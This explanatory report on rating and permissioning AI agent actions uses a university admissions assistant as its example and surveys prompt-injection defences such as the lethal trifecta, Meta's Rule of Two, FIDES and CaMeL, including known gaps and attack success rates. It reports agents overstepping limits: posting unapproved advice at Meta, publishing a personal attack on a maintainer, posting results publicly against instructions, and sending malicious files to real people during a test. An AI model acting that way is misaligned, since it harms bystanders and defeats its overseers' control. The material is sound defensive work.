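If the paragraph goes only to the officer who asked for it, the audience rating is 0. The officer may spot the wrong date. If not, the harm depends on what the officer does next.

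A result that only a team of 12 sees gets a 1. Somebody may give an applicant the wrong date over the phone before anyone notices the mistake, but the head of admissions can correct it at the next morning's meeting and ask who has passed it on.

A list of 4,000 applicants gets a 4. Some will pay for express delivery to meet the wrong date, and others may give up because their school can't produce a transcript in time. The office can send a correction to the same addresses, but if one reader in fifty misses it, 80 people will still have the wrong date. If the 4,000 were university staff, the rating would be 2, because most of them would have no reason to act on the paragraph and the university could reach them through their managers.

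The public page also gets a 4, although it is worse than the list in one respect, because the office has no addresses to send a correction to. Applicants may have copied the date into a discussion forum, and a search engine or another AI assistant may keep repeating it after the office fixes the page. The scale doesn't capture this difference, so an office that often sends bulk mail might want to add a grade.

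### What software can check

Software can do most of the counting. A mail system can expand a group into its members, compare every address with an allow-list of approved recipients, and hold a message for ten minutes before sending it. A file system can report whether a folder is private, and a publishing tool can block posting when a page is set to "public".

An allow-list would stop the outside address in the memory attack if it covers the copy fields as well as the main one. It wouldn't stop a letter from going to the wrong applicant, because every applicant's address is on the list. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher posing as an agent's owner reported a false emergency about a named person and told the agent to warn all its e-mail contacts. The agent complied, and within minutes several people were asking about the message. An allow-list built from the agent's contacts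 would also have let all of those messages through. A limit on the number of recipients would have been more likely to stop them, and Stanford recommends rate limits for agents in general.

Delayed sending gives the office time to catch a mistake and cancel the message before anyone receives it. But the delay is useless if no one looks at the message during those ten minutes.

An organisation should also test the checks before relying on them. One of Stanford's suggested acceptance tests is "no external emails without approval". The admissions office could run this test on a system with invented applicants by giving the assistant a task that calls for an external email and seeing whether it sends the message without approval.

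Software can count the 4,000 recipients of a message, but it can't reliably predict what they will do with it. They might forward it, mistake a conditional offer for a firm one, or pass a clumsy sentence about one of them to a newspaper that prints it.

### Does internal mean safe?

Letting an agent post freely inside the organisation can cause problems even when only colleagues see the posts, as an incident at Meta in March 2026 shows. According to The Information, which broke the story from internal messages and an incident report, a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

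The answer was wrong, but an employee acted on it, and for almost two hours Meta employees could reach company and user data they were not authorised to see. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company said that no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

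Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that a footer identified it as a bot, and that further checks by the engineer who followed the advice would have prevented the incident. This is a fair defence of the agent, since a person could have posted the same bad advice, but it does little to justify unrestricted internal posting. A colleague with the right access could act on the answer inside Meta's systems, while an outsider who read it couldn't. On the scale above, a private reply to the engineer would have been a 0 and the forum post a 2.

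A mistake is usually easier to correct with an internal audience than an external one, but internal readers may be able to do more damage by acting on it. Before letting an agent post internally without approval, an organisation should therefore check what those readers can change.

### When agents publish or send messages unasked

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had closed a code change that the agent submitted, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), quotes the agent's anonymous operator. The operator had told the agent to set up a website and blog frequently about its work, but denies requesting the post or reading it in advance.

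Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator was behind the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. If the operator's account is true, a general permission to blog was enough to let the agent publish about 1,100 words on a named stranger. Such a permission has an audience rating of 4 from the first day, even if the early posts are dull.

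The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online, and the operator kept the agent running for another six days. Meanwhile, 404 Media reported that Ars Technica had published and then withdrawn an article about the affair that contained quotations made up by AI. Nobody could have predicted this by checking the agent's original post.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a different failure, in which the agent had explicit instructions about the audience. The company had told a model under test to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the public benchmark the model was working on asks for results on GitHub, and the model followed the benchmark's instructions. The results described a better way to train a small language model, so they did no obvious harm to readers. Other competitors adopted and cited the method, according to the newsletter Subtle Reality Shift,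 so the disclosure could not be undone. Enterprise DNA reports that OpenAI paused internal access to the model and later restored it in a limited form under tighter controls.

Agents can also contact people directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, an agent sent deceptive messages and harmful files to members of the public. The institute had switched off safety filters and deliberately allowed internet access, and it has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The figures are therefore little evidence of how an office assistant would behave, but the test does show that people unconnected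 to a task can become part of its audience if the agent has an open channel to them. The institute also admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran.

### What audience adds to reversibility

The reversibility and audience ratings overlap whenever an action sends something to outsiders, since deliberate disclosure is always R4. They differ for actions that stay inside the organization. Deleting files may be hard to undo even if hardly anyone sees it happen, and hundreds of people could read a staff forum post that may be easy to correct.

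Identifying the audience first helps, because a single outside reader rules out an R1 rating even if a backup exists.

For the admissions office, the audience ratings are as follows:

| Action | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Search the course catalogue | 0 | The university runs the catalogue itself |
| Summarise a file for one officer | 0 | Only that officer sees the summary, and the university has an agreement with the model's supplier |
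| Change an applicant's status | 1 | Only the admissions team can see the database, and applicants can't see the status until a letter goes out |
| E-mail a decision to an applicant | 3 | The message has one recipient and no copies |
| Publish a notice on the website | 4 | None; anyone may read it |
| Delete withdrawn applicants' files | 1 | Only admissions and IT staff can see that the files are gone |

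The summary is the easiest to underrate, because the outside company that runs the language model also receives the file. Stanford tells its staff to keep sensitive data out of AI tools that are not covered by a university agreement. Without such an agreement, the office should rate the summary 3, the same as a letter to an outsider.

The status change becomes a 3 if the applicants' portal shows it immediately. The e-mail becomes a 4 if the assistant can send decisions to a whole list in one call, so the office may want to give it a tool that accepts only one address at a time.

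## Rating data sensitivity and following data as it moves

An e-mail to one applicant has the same audience whether it contains a campus map or a medical report, so an organisation has to rate the sensitivity of the data too. Many organisations already have tiers for this that they drew up for human staff. Stanford has aligned its risk tiers for AI systems with its existing data classification.

| Tier | What the AI system handles or does | Oversight that the tier adds |
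|---|---|---|
| Low | Searches, retrieves and summarises low-risk data for internal use | A deployment checklist and user awareness |
| Moderate | Analyses internal business data, informs internal decisions, uses a few tools in fixed workflows | Regular monitoring, accuracy tests, a way to reach a person |
| High | Makes tool calls that affect administrative, high-risk or health data, or takes actions that are hard to reverse | Human oversight, a data risk assessment, annual review, a tested kill switch |

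Stanford lists student admissions screening as an example of high risk, so an assistant that summarises files for the people who decide admissions is probably high risk too.

Fixed tiers settle most cases in advance, so an officer doesn't have to judge each document. Software can enforce the tiers, for instance by hiding every folder marked "high risk" from the agent. But a tier rates a document on its own, and the harm from disclosing the document also depends on where it goes and what else is known.

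### Why a fixed tier is not enough

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy means the appropriate flow of information, not secrecy. Under her theory of contextual integrity, information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The theory describes each flow with five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms. The terms, which she calls the transmission principle, might be that the recipient keeps the information confidential or that the law requires its disclosure.

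Say an applicant tells the disability office about her epilepsy so that it can arrange a suitable room. The assistant does what she expected if it passes this on to the housing team for that purpose, but it breaks the terms on which she gave the information if it puts the same sentence into a summary for the selection panel. A "high risk" label on the sentence can't distinguish between these uses, so the office would have to block both or allow both.

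Contextual integrity is hard to use as a permission rule because most of the norms it relies on are unwritten and people disagree about them. An office can still use its five parameters as a checklist when deciding which recipients and purposes to approve.

Tiers also miss facts that are harmless separately but sensitive together. Suppose the assistant drafts a newsletter saying that one new student comes from a certain village school and will start in January. According to another page on the university's website, only students recovering from medical treatment may start in January. Anyone in the village can now work out who has been ill, although all three facts had the lowest rating. A person could make the same mistake, but an agent can search forty folders in a minute and combine facts that nobody would have collected by hand. Someone therefore has to rate the finished text as well as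 the individual facts used to write it.

Lasting memory causes a different problem. IMDA describes an agent's memory as information in short- or long-term storage that the model can use, sometimes from earlier interactions. If the assistant saves a note about a medical certificate on Monday, the note may turn up in an unrelated letter on Thursday. The certificate was marked "high risk", but the note won't be unless the software copies the mark across. The office could switch memory off or keep a separate memory for each applicant. Otherwise, it needs to keep the rating attached to the data.

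### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some rules look at what an agent can do in combination instead of rating each item. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the best known of them. As Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains, an attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of the following:

- access to private data;
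- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally.

Planted instructions can lead an agent to leak data because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one sequence of text, and can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. The theft requires data to steal, a planted instruction and a way to get the data out, so it fails if any of the three is missing. The last is the hardest to rule out, since even a request to load an image can carry data out.

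Willison advises people who combine tools from different suppliers to avoid the trifecta entirely. He distrusts products that detect injections, because an attacker can keep trying even against one that catches 95% of attacks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harms other than theft. Its three properties are:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data;
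- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent may have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, it may not work autonomously, and its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads the web and has the user's private details, so a person confirms each booking. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, but its browser has none of the user's logins.

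An agent can also switch pairs partway through. It might browse the internet first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because the trifecta had covered only data theft. He also described a study in which researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked twelve published defences against injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Trajectory Labs' tests suggest that some models have since become much more resistant to injection, so an injection is less likely to work now than when Meta wrote the rule. The rule still makes sense where a single successful injection would do serious harm.

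Critics objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without B, although Meta's original diagram marked that pair as safe. One of the rule's authors agreed, and Meta changed the diagram. The author added that B covers any sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much. On that reading, the rule works, but it depends heavily on what the organisation counts as sensitive. Meta also describes the rule as a supplement to other protections, and the rule doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes.

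Another objection is that many useful agents need all three properties. Under the rule, a person must then supervise them, and that person may approve everything without reading it. Meta concedes that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background, and hopes that automated overseers will eventually take over.

The rule also leaves a gap because it applies to only one session at a time. An agent with A and C could read a malicious web page and save a note. The next day, an agent with B and C could read the note as if a colleague had written it. Both sessions obey the rule unless someone remembers that the note came from an untrusted source.

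The admissions assistant has all three properties. It reads personal statements, has access to applicants' records, and can change a status or send a letter. The office could comply by splitting the work into two sessions. In one, the assistant would read files and write summaries but could not send or change anything. In the other, it would send letters based only on decisions that officers had recorded.

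An applicant could still plant an instruction that makes the summary more flattering. Meta treats misinformation in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome, but in admissions it could determine who gets a place.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, keeps track of where data came from and who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in three steps:

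1. The software labels each piece of data when a tool reads it. The label records who may read the data and whether an untrusted person could have written it.
2. Anything made from several pieces takes the strictest label of its sources. Only people who may read every source may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any source is.
3. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. A message may go out only if all its recipients are permitted readers. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the agent chose it on the basis of trusted data.

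For readers, "strictest" means the overlap between the lists. If x and y are two documents and z is a text made from both, then:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and David may read another, then only Ben and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

In the admissions office, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
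|---|---|---|
| Personal statement | Admissions team and the applicant | No |
| Confidential reference | Admissions team | No |
| Summary of both | Admissions team | No |
| Decision recorded by an officer | Admissions team and the applicant | Yes |
| Letter template | Anyone | Yes |
| Decision e-mail | Admissions team and the applicant | Yes |

The assistant may show the summary to an officer but may not e-mail it to the applicant, who has no right to see the reference. The decision e-mail may go to the applicant because it combines only the officer's decision and the template. If the assistant addresses that e-mail to a different applicant, the check catches the mistake, which an allow-list would miss.

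The reader check limits what an attacker can learn, but an injected instruction could still trigger a harmless-looking message to a permitted reader. The trust check stops planted text from choosing the action. Costa and colleagues note that a system could use the trust check alone for sending, assuming that a trusted user who sends private data probably means to. Requiring both checks is safer for an office that also worries about the model's own mistakes.

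Labels leave some of the problems with fixed tiers unsolved. The strictest of three "public" labels is still "public", so a label check would allow the newsletter about the student who starts in January. A list of permitted readers restricts who may see something, but not for what purpose.

An agent can also reveal information by what it does. If the assistant writes to a particular tutor only when an applicant has a disability, the tutor learns about the disability just by receiving a message. Costa and colleagues' guarantee, explicit secrecy, does not cover such indirect leaks. They argue that preventing these leaks would essentially mean blocking every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything secret.

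### How FIDES keeps the agent useful

A simple version of this system soon becomes unusable, because once the assistant has read one personal statement, the software treats its whole conversation as untrusted and blocks every later status change. Researchers call this label creep. The session check in Waghmare and Sufi's system has a similar weakness.

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids some of this by hiding data from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

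If a task requires reading the contents, the planner can send them to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The second model's answer also goes into a variable. The planner may open that variable, but the planner's conversation then takes on the answer's label. The software can limit the answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction, and an organisation may then decide to let the planner act on the answer. For example, the planner could learn that an e-mail contains a meeting request without seeing the e-mail.

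Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of injection attacks. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The figures for successful attacks exclude cases that the researchers found the benchmark had misjudged. The last column is a simple average of the four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
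|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, while hiding data recovered only a small part of the lost work. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through even though it still hid data. Some of the lost tasks were ones the system is supposed to refuse. Many banking tasks told the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside, which is what an injection does. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on travel from 41% to 68%.

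The zero in the attack column may not carry over to a real office. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real office doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose. If it wrongly marks one as trusted, the checks won't stop an instruction planted there.

### How CaMeL differs

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, also separates planning from reading, but it fixes the plan at the start. As TechSpot explains, one model plans the actions without seeing any e-mails or documents, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted content without access to tools. The plan is a short program, and the interpreter that runs it traces where each piece of data came from and can block an action or ask the user to confirm it.

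*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) states the resulting guarantee, which is that untrusted data may influence which of the planned branches the program takes but can't add a new one. Because the plan can't change, CaMeL struggles with tasks in which the next step depends on a document's contents. FIDES plans one step at a time and can open a variable, but doing so limits what it can do afterwards.

Fixing the plan in advance doesn't make the data in it safe. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But a deceptive web page could still mislead the model that reads the screen and so send the program down a harmful branch already in the plan. Data policies are also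 harder to apply to these agents, because a click can mean anything from closing a window to deleting a file.

CaMeL also treats everything the user types as trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a gap. An officer who pastes an applicant's e-mail into a request passes untrusted text to the planning model.

The loss in completed tasks varies widely between tests. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from defences such as FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30% on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much larger loss in its rerun of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The rerun used CaMeL's published code with an adapter, so the low score may be partly due to the set-up.

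*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tests a looser design that lets the model reading untrusted text use tools as long as the labels permit it. With policies on, this system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL in AgentDojo's Slack setting. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks even with their policies off, so the test was too easy to show whether the looser design is equally secure.

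### Reducing the cost of labels

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that the main benefit of labels is that the agent asks for approval less often, which a count of completed tasks doesn't show. A basic agent asks a person before every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when a check fails. They therefore measured what share of AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3%, the basic agent with labels 35.5% and FIDES 50.1%.

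Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but gives the planner the policies so that the planner can avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If an e-mail contains a list of ten jobs, the user can read and endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions.

The results rest on the assumption that people recognise and reject attacks when asked, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do. An endorsement could make such a mistake worse, since one careless click approves all ten jobs. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent button for releasing private data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, as Nissenbaum also argues.

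Changing how agents work together can also reduce label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that pass data to one another and keep every label they pick up. They ran thousands of randomly generated tasks, without a language model, and counted how many tool calls ended up with a "sensitive" label.

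Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly than when everything went through a central coordinator. In groups of five agents carrying out tasks of twenty calls, four of them sensitive, using a coordinator added about five percentage points to the share of sensitive calls. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread. An admissions office could do this by having one agent read files and another answer questions about courses. But no arrangement stopped the spread completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

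Software could also apply labels more selectively. A summary of ten e-mails may draw on only two of them, but the standard rule gives it the labels of all ten. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected the result and keeps only their labels. Under a policy like that of FIDES, it blocked all 34 attack calls. The estimate can be wrong, so this approach loses some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

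*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) shows that the standard rule can both raise many false alarms and miss many cases where data influenced the agent. FIDES-style labels raised false alarms in 94 of 140 test cases where data did not affect the later action. They caught only 17 of 40 cases where data affected the agent's decision without appearing in the output. On the same cases, NeuroTaint, the tracking system the paper proposes, raised one false alarm and caught 37 of the 40. But it wrongly raised an alarm in all 14 cases where several sources covered the same topic, compared with nine for the FIDES-style labels.

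### Asking only when privacy is at stake

An agent could also act alone until it is about to disclose something sensitive, and only then ask. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to this. Each of the 450 US participants had an agent speak for them in a group chat with scripted agents, either in a work meeting or in a discussion of a family trip. Participants supplied real personal information, including facts they did not want the others in the chat to know.

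The researchers divided the participants among nine conditions. The agent asked before every message, asked only when a detector found something sensitive, or never asked. It also had access to all of the participant's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none.

People whose agent asked only about sensitive messages reported less concern about privacy and more trust than those whose agent asked every time. They also felt more in control, although they had fewer chances to intervene. Concern and trust did not differ significantly between people whose agent never asked and those whose agent always asked. Access to all the information raised concern in every group, but least when the agent asked selectively.

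The evidence that selective asking helps people notice leaks is weaker. When the agent asked selectively, 68% of people correctly identified whether it had leaked something, compared with 62% when it always asked and 58% when it never asked. With about 150 people in each group, the six-point gap between asking selectively and always asking could easily be due to chance.

People can also feel in control without being protected. The detector, another language model, raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 that contained sensitive information, about one in six of the sensitive messages. An agent that asks only about flagged messages would send the missed ones without review. Participants who experienced a missed warning reported lower trust, so at least some of them seem to have noticed. A detector like this would be useful to an admissions office alongside the reader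 check, but it would be a poor replacement for that check.

### Rating the six actions

This scale for data sensitivity covers both disclosure and alteration:

| Rating | Data that the action reads, changes or sends |
|---|---|
| 0 | Public data that the agent only reads |
| 1 | Data that is not secret but could mislead people if it were wrong |
| 2 | Internal data that could cause inconvenience or embarrassment |
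| 3 | Data about identifiable people that could cost them a place, a job or money |
| 4 | Health records, identity documents or passwords, or a large collection of data rated 3 |

The most sensitive item determines the rating. For the admissions assistant, this gives:

| Action | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Search the course catalogue | 0 | The search terms contain nothing from an applicant's file |
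| Summarise a file for one officer | 4 | The file includes medical certificates and passport numbers |
| Change an applicant's status | 3 | The assistant sees only the applicant's name and status |
| E-mail a decision to an applicant | 3 | The letter contains only the decision and standard text |
| Publish a notice on the website | 1 | The notice uses only public facts, such as deadlines |
| Delete withdrawn applicants' files | 4 | The files include the same documents as those of current applicants |

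The office can lower the rating for summaries to 3 by keeping medical and identity documents in a folder that the assistant can't open. Officers would then have to read those documents themselves, which applicants may expect anyway.

The e-mail and the website notice keep their ratings only if the assistant starts each one in a fresh session without access to earlier notes. If it has just summarised a file, its next e-mail could include something from a medical certificate, so the e-mail's rating rises to 4. The notice's rating rises to 4 for the same reason, and the notice would then combine the most sensitive data in the office with the widest audience.

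## Combining the ratings into a permission decision

An action's three ratings often differ. Summarising an applicant's file for one officer, for example, scores 0 for reversibility and audience but 4 for data sensitivity. The office needs a rule for combining the ratings into one permission. It also has to consider whether three ratings are enough, because most published schemes use more.

### What the published schemes rate

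IMDA and Stanford both sort agents by risk, and researchers have proposed two other schemes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets limits on how far AI systems may act alone when they write, defend and test software. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how people and agents should hand tasks to one another.

| Scheme | What it judges | Which of the three criteria it includes | What else it rates | How it combines them |
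|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | A use case | Reversibility, data sensitivity, and access to external systems in place of audience | Tolerance for error, scope of actions, and several factors that make mistakes more likely | No formula |
| Stanford | A whole AI system | All three | Autonomy and influence on decisions | One matching feature is enough for a tier |
| Ghanem | A type of action | Reversibility | Consequence, urgency, ease of checking, exposure to attackers | A set of conditions for each level of autonomy |
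| Tomašev and colleagues | A task | Reversibility and data sensitivity | Nine other characteristics | Trade-offs within fixed limits |

IMDA treats risk as a product of a mistake's impact and its likelihood, and lists factors for each. An agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task and of the whole system affect likelihood, as does relying on an outside supplier whose agent the organisation can't fully inspect. Access to external systems appears in both lists. An agent that uses outside services can do more damage because it can leak data to them, and it is more likely to go wrong because web pages can carry injected instructions.

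Keeping impact and likelihood separate helps an organisation choose a remedy. Giving the admissions office's assistant a fixed procedure for sending letters makes a wrong letter less likely but no less harmful, while keeping medical details out of the letters reduces the harm from mistakes but not their frequency. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk, so two organisations could fill in the same lists and reach opposite decisions.

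Stanford's tiers are more definite, but a system can fit two of them at once. A system belongs in the high tier if it has any one of several features, such as handling high-risk data or taking actions that are hard to reverse. The low tier uses the same "any of the following" wording, and one of its features is read-only access. A read-only assistant that handles high-risk data therefore fits both tiers. The sensible approach is to start from the highest tier and stop at the first one that fits, so that the system's riskiest feature determines its tier.

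Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task. Besides reversibility and the amount of sensitive context, they include complexity, the seriousness of a failure ("criticality"), uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources needed, legal and other constraints, how easily someone can check the result, and how far success is a matter of taste. The delegator then looks for the best balance between goals such as cost, speed, quality and privacy. A solution qualifies if no available alternative is better on one goal without being worse on another. Many solutions usually qualify, so this test can't decide by itself whether to grant permission. Balancing can also let a saving in time make up for a greater danger. Tomašev and colleagues avoid this for privacy by setting a strict limit on leaks that no saving can justify exceeding.

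Under their simpler proposal for permissions, an agent may hold standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and not critical. In fields such as healthcare, where tasks are critical and need a lot of sensitive context, the agent gets access only for as long as the task lasts, and a person may have to approve that access first. After a failure, the system may automatically hand a reversible task to another agent, but it must stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

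### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

IMDA's framework includes a company's account of turning ratings like these into permissions. Dayos, a Singapore firm that sells automation software, replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent. Before switching the agent on, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

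| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Corrections to how two systems exchange data, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
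| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Live software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

This is Dayos's own account, and the agent runs on the platform Dayos sells. The company reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the tier boundaries are in the right place.

The first tier looks the most doubtful. Dayos calls password resets and access requests fully reversible and says errors there do no lasting damage. But if the wrong person gets access, revoking it doesn't undo what they have already read. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to passwords and access rights in R3, where a person decides each time.

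The tiers also assume that severity and reversibility go together, so they don't cover tickets that are minor but irreversible, or severe but easy to undo. These are the tickets for which an organisation most needs a rule. Dayos's third question concerns the reviewer rather than the harm. If nobody can realistically review an action, that could be a reason to let the agent act alone or to keep the agent away from it.

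### Three rules applied to six actions

Three simple rules for the admissions office treat a rating of 3 or 4 as severe:

- **Average:** add the three ratings and divide by three. The assistant must ask if the result is 3 or more.
- **Maximum:** the assistant must ask if any single rating is 3 or more.
- **Targeted:** the assistant must ask if reversibility is 3 or more, or if data rated 3 or more reaches an audience rated 2 or more.

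The targeted rule treats an audience rated 2 (a large internal group) or higher as wide. A higher threshold would add almost nothing, because deliberately sending anything to outsiders already gets a 4 for reversibility.

| Action | Reversibility, audience, sensitivity | Average | Average rule | Maximum rule | Targeted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the course catalogue | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Alone | Alone | Alone |
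| Summarise a file for one officer | 0, 0, 4 | 1.33 | Alone | Ask | Alone |
| Change an applicant's status | 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 | Alone | Ask | Alone |
| E-mail a decision to an applicant | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Publish a notice on the website | 4, 4, 1 | 3.00 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Delete withdrawn applicants' files | 3, 1, 4 | 2.67 | Alone | Ask | Ask |

The average rule lets the assistant delete files containing passports and medical certificates without asking. The deletion scores 3 and 4 on two criteria, but only 1 for audience because few people would see that the files had gone, and this pulls the average below the cut-off. A small audience doesn't make the deletion less serious, and may even mean that nobody notices it for months.

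Lowering the cut-off to 2 would fix this case and make the average rule give the same six answers as the targeted rule, but no cut-off works in general. If the assistant permanently erased the only copy of an officer's interview timetable, the ratings would be 4, 0 and 1. The average is 1.67, so the assistant still wouldn't have to ask. An action rated 4, 0 and 0 and an action rated 1, 1 and 2 both average 1.33, so any cut-off that makes the assistant ask about the first also makes it ask about the second.

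### Other ways of adding up

Averages have another weakness, which is that the numbers are only labels in order of severity. Nothing guarantees that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 0 to 1. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, tells users of its scoring system for AI agents not to average scores across findings for this reason. The system rates security flaws, and its own formula nevertheless adds up ten ratings of the same kind:

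score = (V + (10 − V) × F/10 × T) × M

V is the technical severity of the flaw from 0 to 10. F is the sum of ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, lasting memory and the power of its tools. T reflects whether attackers already have a working method, and M reduces the score by up to a third if safeguards are strong. So a flaw that would be minor in ordinary software can get a high score in a powerful agent, and OWASP then recommends restricting the agent instead of just repairing the flaw. This advice is useful to a security team, but none of the ten ratings covers whether anyone can undo the agent's actions.

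*KYA* (2026), a proposed trust system for agents, also adds up points, to a score out of 100. In its example of a bank's loan department, one agent handles financial data, can override loan decisions and runs without supervision. The system multiplies this agent's score by 1.25 because it combines an administrator's tool with financial data. The agent still gets only 77, below the 85 at which the automatic stop for approval begins.

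The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) multiplies four ratings: how critical the system is, how autonomous the AI is, what its permissions allow and how far the damage could spread. The Alliance likes multiplication because a small improvement on one factor reduces the whole score. But multiplying can let a low rating on one factor hide a severe rating on another, even more than averaging does. With ratings from 1 to 4, three 2s multiply to 8, while a 4 and two 1s multiply to only 4.

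Scores like these are better suited to deciding which agents to examine first than to deciding what an agent may do alone. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which scores agents on six factors including data sensitivity and external exposure, says its score is for sorting agents and does not replace expert review.

### Letting the worst rating decide

Computer security has long used the maximum rule. NIST (2004), the US standards institute, described a federal standard under which agencies rate their information systems by the greatest harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do. *L3M* (2026) builds a similar rule into software that runs agents. A tool with several possible effects gets the tier of the effect that is hardest to undo. The tool's maker may declare it harder to undo than that, but if they declare it easier, the software will not start.

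Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, apply the rule to whole agents. They rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve points, and a single 3 makes the agent high-risk. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. For example, a system that gives doctors or bankers information for their decisions averages only 1.42, but it is high-risk because it works with regulated data and gets a 3 for data sensitivity.

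Liu and colleagues also use an average, with a cut-off of 1.5, to separate medium from low risk, but it never changes the result. An agent is low-risk only if all twelve ratings are 1, which gives an average of 1, and a single 2 makes it medium. None of their seven example agents is low-risk, and four are high-risk. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is too restrictive and reply that strict rules encourage better products in the long run. That may be true of a one-time review before an agent goes into service, but a permission rule applies to every call.

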